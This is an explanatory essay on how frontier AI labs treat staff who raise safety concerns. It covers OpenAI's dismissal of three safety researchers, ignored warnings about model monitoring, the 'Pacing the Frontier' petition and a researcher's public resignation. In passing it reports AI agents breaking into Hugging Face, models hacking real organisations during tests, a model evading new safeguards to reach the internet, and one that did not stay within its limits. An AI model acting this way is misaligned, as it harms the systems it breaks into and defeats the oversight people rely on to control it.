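- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor AI.
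- Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He said that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it, and discussed the work with a board member and a senior executive.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues explain that she had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported the mistake within minutes when she opened a sensitive message. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

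Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked for answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. The researchers do not appear to have sued or complained to a government agency, so no judge has tested either account.

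California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major lab had identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, not retaliation, but the case could bring internal documents about the company's culture into court.

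### How strong the case for retaliation is

The researchers can point to several suspicious facts. OpenAI dismissed three of its best-known internal safety advocates on the same afternoon, within a month of their public criticism, and would not put its reasons in writing. The reasons it gave Korbak and Balesni in person concerned contact with safety organisations, though such contact was part of their work.

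OpenAI can answer that it had tolerated the three researchers' criticism for months and had appointed Korbak to work with METR. It has announced no action against the hundreds of other employees who signed the petition. A newspaper article about a secret design is an ordinary reason to start an inquiry, and the security team questioned other people too. The company also had little to gain from retaliating against respected researchers while Congress and the press were watching.

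The two explanations are unusually hard to separate in this case because the safety work and the alleged misconduct may have been the same conversations. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered secret, he might have been helping an auditor and breaking a rule in the same message. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats other employees who talk to outsiders on Signal. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If dozens of his colleagues used them with business contacts and kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would look much weaker.

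Balesni has raised a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported that part of him hoped the cause was a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". If tired investigators sincerely but wrongly concluded that the three had leaked, the dismissals would be unjust but not necessarily retaliation. They would be retaliation if the investigators suspected the three partly because they were critics.

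The law also might not protect the researchers, even if they are right about the motive. California's whistleblower laws list who an employee can report to, and the list does not include METR, Redwood Research or the users of X. The researchers' warnings to executives could count, but only if they described a danger or a breach of law that the statutes cover.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Beiermeister, January 2026 | Balesni, Korbak and Wang, October 2026 |
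|---|---|---|---|
| Protected speech | Doubtful, since weak security may not be illegal | Possible, if she reasonably believed the feature would break the law | Possible for internal warnings, unlikely for posts on X |
| Employer's knowledge | The board had his memo | She objected inside the company | They spoke up inside the company and in public |
| Harm | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |
| Evidence of a causal link | His account of what OpenAI told him | Timing | Timing, and reasons that stayed vague |
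| OpenAI's explanation | A leak, which he denies | Discrimination, which she denies | Mishandled information, which they deny |

### Disputed dismissals at Google and Meta

Companies other than OpenAI have had similar disputes. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, disagreed with managers who wanted her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take her name off it. After she set conditions for staying, Google said it was accepting her resignation, but she said it had fired her.

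Two months later Google dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. According to press reports, she had been using software to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell's case poses the same problem as the one at OpenAI, because the alleged breach of confidentiality was closely connected to the complaint.

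Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025, claiming that it had fired him for reporting serious security failures. Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that the US Department of Labor had already rejected his complaint. His concern was about users' data rather than AI models, but he took his retaliation claim to court, which few AI researchers have done.

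These cases do not show which company treats critics worst. A lab whose staff often criticise it in public will probably have more disputed dismissals than one whose staff say nothing, even if it is more tolerant of criticism.

### How a justified dismissal deters others

When a company dismisses a critic, colleagues rarely see the evidence against that person. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her company punishes critics. She estimates that a company that punishes critics has a 30 per cent chance of dismissing three prominent ones together in any one year, and that a company that doesn't has a 5 per cent chance, since critics sometimes break rules too. If three such dismissals happen, she should raise her estimate that her company punishes critics from 20 to 60 per cent (0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.04)). Because she hasn't seen the evidence, her reasoning would be correct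 even if all three had sold secrets.

Companies want dismissals for leaking to deter further leaks. The damage to safety comes from vague reasons for dismissal. An employee who knows that a colleague was dismissed for sending a particular file to a journalist can avoid doing that and still criticise the company. If all she knows is that he "breached trust" while working with auditors, she may stop talking to auditors. Korbak and colleagues wrote that staff were "left guessing where the line is".

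Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues had said they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and his former colleagues have not confirmed this under their own names, though people who were afraid would be unlikely to. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the dismissals will make people at other labs more cautious too, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them.

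### What a company could disclose

OpenAI's research leaders said they generally keep employment matters private and that a public exchange would not resolve the dispute. They have some reason for caution, because a detailed accusation might reveal the secret the company is trying to protect, identify a witness or lead to a defamation lawsuit. A company can still reassure its remaining staff in several ways.

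The easiest remedy is to publish clear rules on outside contact. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with safety organisations. The rules could say which subjects are off limits, which messaging apps staff may use and who can approve an exception. Anthropic's instructions on METR do part of this by naming the categories of information that staff must withhold. With clear rules, employees would know what is allowed when they talk to an auditor, though the rules would not settle whether the October dismissals were fair.

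A company could also give dismissed employees its reasons in writing and let them decide whether to publish, which would address most of the worry about their privacy. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, and said he expected it would not.

In a serious dispute, the company could ask an outside reviewer whom both sides accept, such as a retired judge, to examine the case. Without publishing any secrets, she could report whether a written rule existed, whether the employee broke it, whether others who broke it kept their jobs, and whether the people who started the inquiry had complained about the employee's criticism. The effect on colleagues would depend on her independence. Suppose she would clear an innocent company 90 per cent of the time and a guilty one 20 per cent of the time. If she cleared the company, the engineer's suspicion should fall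 from 60 to 25 per cent. If the company picked a reviewer who would clear it whatever the facts, the engineer would have no reason to change her mind.

OpenAI has used outside reviewers in an employment dispute before. After Sam Altman's removal and return in November 2023, the law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. A review of three researchers' dismissals would presumably be smaller and cheaper.

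The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. It has not done so, and in November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the terms may not reassure an anxious employee. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo is allowed to say so. But to ask for confirmation, Apollo would presumably have to show OpenAI the claim, which could reveal which employee made it.

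## What happened to concerns that staff did raise

An employee can raise a safety concern without being punished and still not change the decision. Suppose an engineer tells an executive on Tuesday that a safety test ran on the wrong version of the model. He thanks her, and nobody punishes her, but the company releases the model on Friday as planned. It is unclear whether he understood what she said.

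Staff are free to speak if critics later do as well in their careers as equally good colleagues who kept quiet. The same comparison would show whether a company has a compliance culture.

The reply is the best evidence of whether someone was heard. If the executive writes that two more weeks of training barely changed the model, and attaches the figures, he has addressed her evidence, even if he overrules her. If he writes only that the launch is on Friday, he may not have read her evidence at all.

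The hardest outcome to show is that a concern changed a decision. This requires evidence of an earlier plan, a departure from it, and a link between the departure and the concern, such as a message or a witness. No other event should account for the change. An executive may also change a decision only to end an argument, without having listened to the concern.

### The emails about monitoring

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times reported that, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the report, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. The employees said OpenAI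 added no security measures afterwards.

OpenAI executives did answer the two employees, although the headline says the company ignored them. As the Times describes it, the answer was about the schedule and not about monitoring, so the employees were not heard in the sense above. Their warning reached people who could act on it, and those people put the launch date first. This is the most direct evidence so far that a deadline outweighed a specific safety concern at a frontier lab.

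The Times saw the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on memory. But it did not publish them in full, so readers cannot judge how precise the warning was. The claim that nothing changed comes only from the employees. The newspaper disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Two employees told the Times that staff had for months raised concerns about testing, and had also asked about weaknesses in software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said executives brushed these questions aside or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting safety issues. He conceded "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing.

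Better monitoring might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI's monitoring did raise an alarm on 27 June and the on-call staff let the test continue. The emails would be more damaging if their senders had also asked who could stop a test and on what grounds, but the Times did not report that they did. Hindsight also makes the emails look stronger, since executives at a large lab may receive dozens of warnings a year, and after a disaster reporters look for the one that came true. To judge whether the executives were careless, an outsider would need to know how they handled the other warnings.

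Outsiders who reported flaws described a similar reception. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and the company paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. He said his report sat in the official system until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI said it had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported.

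Wardle had nothing to fear from OpenAI, but his report still stalled. This suggests that a busy company can lose some concerns by sorting them badly, even if every employee feels safe speaking up. It also suggests that knowing the right person can help more than using the official channel, which puts new employees and contractors at a disadvantage.

### Years of complaints about security

Some OpenAI staff had complained about security since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They took their concerns to top leaders and the board. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

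Their main complaint was overly broad access. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, so anyone with access to it could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The store's size and disorder may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store did not contain the models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

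That reply deals with the substance of the complaint, but the company gave it to journalists and may never have given it to the staff. AsiaOne also reported that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work and that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on improving security. The figure of a quarter comes from one unnamed person.

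The company eventually did something like what its critics had wanted, but years after they first asked and within weeks of the Hugging Face breach. The breach is more likely than the complaints to have prompted the change. The complaints may still have helped, because a company can fix its security faster if employees have already listed the faults. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks competition explains the delay. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

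### Pauses and a shelved release

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both made expensive decisions that favored caution. The table lists the cause that the company or press reports gave for each.

| Decision | Reported cause | Part played by staff concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training after the July breach | The breach | Staff had warned about monitoring, but nobody credits them with the pause |
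| Anthropic pauses riskier training in August | Uncertain; its models had hacked real systems during tests | Uncertain |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models in September | A model got past new safeguards and reached the internet | Uncertain |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra in September | Test results and researchers' security concerns | Direct |

Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Employees told the Times that Altman was not closely involved in security, so he may not have seen the emails about monitoring. But staff had been describing such dangers to the company's leaders for years, and their descriptions evidently had not affected him the way a real attack did.

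Anthropic announced its own pause on 31 August in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests. The timing suggests that those incidents caused the pause, although it is also consistent with pressure from worried staff.

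OpenAI's latest model triggered the September pause by getting through safeguards that the company had added after the summer. When OpenAI then reviewed older records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time. Those results would have given executives reason to stop the training even if no employee had complained.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a concern inside a lab stopped a release, because the company itself gave the concern as its reason. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it. On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the model, citing security concerns raised by its researchers.

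It differs from the engineer's case in two ways. Researchers who test a model before release are doing what the company asked, whereas the engineer has to volunteer a problem nobody asked about. OpenAI was also under extraordinary pressure that week, because it had just paused training, politicians were calling for investigations, and the Times was about to publish the story of the emails. A release that went wrong in October would have done the company far more harm than one in May, so executives had more reason to act on a concern they might have ignored four months earlier.

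### Greg Brockman's donation

Staff had a clearer effect on a political decision. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had pledged $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that opposes strict AI regulation. In May 2026 employees confronted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a tense meeting, one of them told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the group.

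Some staff went further and funded a rival group, Guardrails Alliance. By July, seven current employees had given it more than $215,000 of their own money, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. In *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, Lovely (2026) described leaked messages about the dispute from the company's internal chat system. Employees warned management that the donation was damaging OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic, according to a summary in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm.

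At the end of September Brockman told staff that he and his wife, who had given the super PAC $25 million, had no plans to give more for now. He wrote that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Stand With the People*. This is unusually good evidence because Brockman made the decision himself and, in a private message, gave the effect on staff as a reason.

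It may not have been the only reason. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, credited a campaign by progressives to make the group's money toxic, which is also consistent with Brockman's remark about the company's reputation. Brockman did not write that his employees were right about regulation, so they may have changed his decision without persuading him. The group also kept the first $25 million. In October it was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

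Researchers also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting some of it, including an auditing bill in California, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). OpenAI replied that it welcomed internal debate but ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. Other people close to the companies told Curi that executives had adapted because some regulation now looked inevitable. All three accounts could be partly true, and no public document shows how much each explains the change.

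### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,100 people at nearly a dozen AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that no company or country was in a position to slow down alone, so the tools for slowing down together had to exist before a crisis.

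akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatories from that day, has 1,134 entries. Anthropic accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. By that evening Andrew Trask counted 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, and compared them with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. His figures, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the share who had signed at about 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. These shares are rough, and they do not measure agreement, since people may fail to sign because they disagree, are afraid or never saw the petition.

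Signing together lowers each person's risk, mainly because a company can punish only so many people before it hurts itself. Suppose a lab would dismiss at most three employees over a petition, chosen at random. If ten people sign, each has up to a 30 per cent chance of losing her job. If 330 sign, the chance is below 1 per cent. The lab might then dismiss no one, because it would struggle to explain why it had chosen those three.

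A long list of signatories also helps people find out what their colleagues think. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the petition helped establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. An engineer who privately favours a slowdown may assume she is alone until she sees the names of 329 colleagues.

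The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a group's behaviour can depend heavily on who acts first. For example, 100 employees might all agree with a petition but differ in how many names they need to see before signing. One needs none, another needs one, another needs two, and so on up to a person who needs 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the employee who needed one name needs two instead, the petition stops at one signature, although opinion in the company has hardly changed. The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" avoided this problem by collecting names before they published any, so nobody had to be the only public signatory.

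Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employers, who had not yet endorsed the petition when the first people signed. Others may have worried about strangers online or future jobs outside the industry. People who organise a petition are also easier to single out than people who sign it. Jasmine Wang, who had coined the term "pacing", was among the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, though the company gave a different reason.

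Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition within about a day. Dario Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and its chief research officer. Neither company promised to slow its own work as a result. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, thought the wording played down the danger of human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft, but argued that the organisers were right to keep it vague because that let people with very different fears sign.

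### Private chats and the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

The Irish Times reported that by September, staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were discussing the risks in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners. These conversations can help staff find allies, which Asch's experiments suggest makes it easier to disagree with a group. But talking to worried colleagues does not count as voice if none of them has the power to act. It may even relieve the discomfort that would otherwise have led someone to raise their concerns with an executive.

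On 10 September, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a more formal effort, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Unlike a petition, a standing organisation could track whether a company keeps a promise, help an employee word a concern, or raise it for her without naming her. In its announcement, the coalition gave people at the labs two options to consider, leaving or using "your leverage in staying".

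The Coalition's legal position is uncertain. Federal labour law protects employees below the rank of supervisor who act together over their working conditions, but it may not protect a protest about the danger of a product. Staff could argue that exhausting test schedules are both a working condition and a safety problem. It is too early to say whether the Coalition has changed any company's decision.

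### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in posts on X, where he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" and that AI could "kill us all in a decade". He told the Times that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach had added to his fears until "eventually it kind of snapped". His name is on the July petition, so he had raised concerns at least that way about six weeks before he left.

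His effect on colleagues is fairly well documented. *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* (Isaac and Conger) quotes one Anthropic employee who wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat that the Times viewed. Another wrote that he had taken "the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at more than 10 per cent, Julie Steele of OpenAI called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he feared AI would kill everyone. All three spoke under their own names while still employed. They already held these views, but it is probably not a coincidence that they published them in the same week.

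His effect on the leaders is much less certain. That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him. President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

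Coxon may have prompted the essay, but the public evidence so far shows only that it appeared after he spoke. Amodei had been moving in this direction for months. Anthropic called for an internationally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, and Amodei signed the petition in July. Both men may have spoken in the same week because of the summer's incidents. Coxon might have affected when the essay appeared, or how strongly Amodei worded it, without changing what Amodei believed. A dated draft would help settle this. If Amodei had finished most of the essay by 7 September, Coxon can have had little influence on its content.

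The essay did lead to a change that outsiders can check. In it, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, the news agency ANI reported, and in October Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Whoever deserves the credit, this arrangement could help the next researcher who has concerns by giving her someone outside her chain of command to talk to.

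### What a company loses when its critics leave

Hirschman began to think about exit and voice after studying Nigeria's railways, which stayed bad despite competition from road hauliers, contrary to what economists would expect. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost the people who would have complained most effectively. He concluded that when leaving is easy, an organisation can lose its critics before they have made it change.

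Anthropic is the obvious alternative for a worried researcher at OpenAI. Its founders came from OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, who resigned in 2024 and signed the July petition as an Anthropic employee. People with strong fears about AI may have been gathering at Anthropic for years, which could partly explain why the share of staff who signed was about three times as high there as at OpenAI. Amodei's own signature and Anthropic's recruitment of people who worry about AI could also explain the difference.

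If five members of a testing team each had a 40 per cent chance of objecting to a rushed test, independently of one another, the company would have about a 92 per cent chance of hearing at least one objection. If three of them moved to a rival, the chance would fall to 64 per cent. The rival might become safer, but their old company would become less safe, and its remaining staff would seem more content.

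Hirschman also thought that voice works better when people can credibly threaten to leave. This fits the dispute over Brockman's donation, in which staff warned of departures to Anthropic. An investor in OpenAI told Curi that AI companies had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. The threat is most credible from people with many other offers, so data workers have little of this leverage. Curi reported that some top researchers also have favourable vesting schedules, so they lose less money by leaving.

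A threat to resign loses its force once the person has left. Coxon can now criticise Anthropic freely, but he can no longer see its test results or argue in its meetings. By resigning publicly, he may have left the company with more internal critics than it had before, at least for a few weeks. If a researcher keeps her objections to herself and tells colleagues she is leaving to spend more time with her children, her departure puts no pressure on anyone.

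### How much dissent the companies tolerate

Frontier labs tolerate some dissent that few other employers would accept. Hubinger said, roughly, that AI had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth, and he kept his job. An engineer at a car company who announced this about its cars would probably be fired. Several of Coxon's colleagues publicly endorsed his attack on their own employer. OpenAI's staff funded a group that opposes the one its president supports. Curi also reported that researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which suggests that staff can do their employer real commercial and political harm. On this view, fear of punishment cannot be very widespread, and the companies' need for scarce researchers protects dissent better than any written policy.

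However, much of this speech also suits the companies' leaders. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the petition's language. Amodei signed it, and Anthropic had made a similar proposal the month before. Employees who ask the government to restrain every company equally are not asking their own company to fall behind its competitors. Some critics suspect that talk of extinction is good advertising for a powerful product, although the researchers in the Palisade interviews insisted that they were sincere. Even sincere speech can suit a company's leaders, and allowing it does not show that the company would also allow speech they dislike.

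This objection is strong against the petition but weak against the donations to Guardrails Alliance, which plainly did not suit Brockman, or the Anthropic employees who sided with Coxon. The labs do tolerate some unwelcome opinions. There is much less public evidence about employees who object to a particular test or release, especially when the objection would delay the company. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring apparently still worked there in September, so they seem to have been free to speak, but they didn't get an answer about monitoring.

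Dissent can become so familiar that it loses its effect. Hirschman drew on an account by James Thomson, a former White House official, of how the Johnson administration treated colleagues who doubted the Vietnam War. Others listened politely to their objections. The doubters felt they had done their duty, everyone else felt the discussion had been fair, and the policy continued. As their objections became more predictable, the doubters became easier to discount. A lab where half the researchers openly fear extinction could treat a warning in the same way. If the engineer has been telling colleagues for two years that AI is dangerous, an executive may hear her message about the version number as more of the same, even though it describes a specific fault that he could check in ten minutes.
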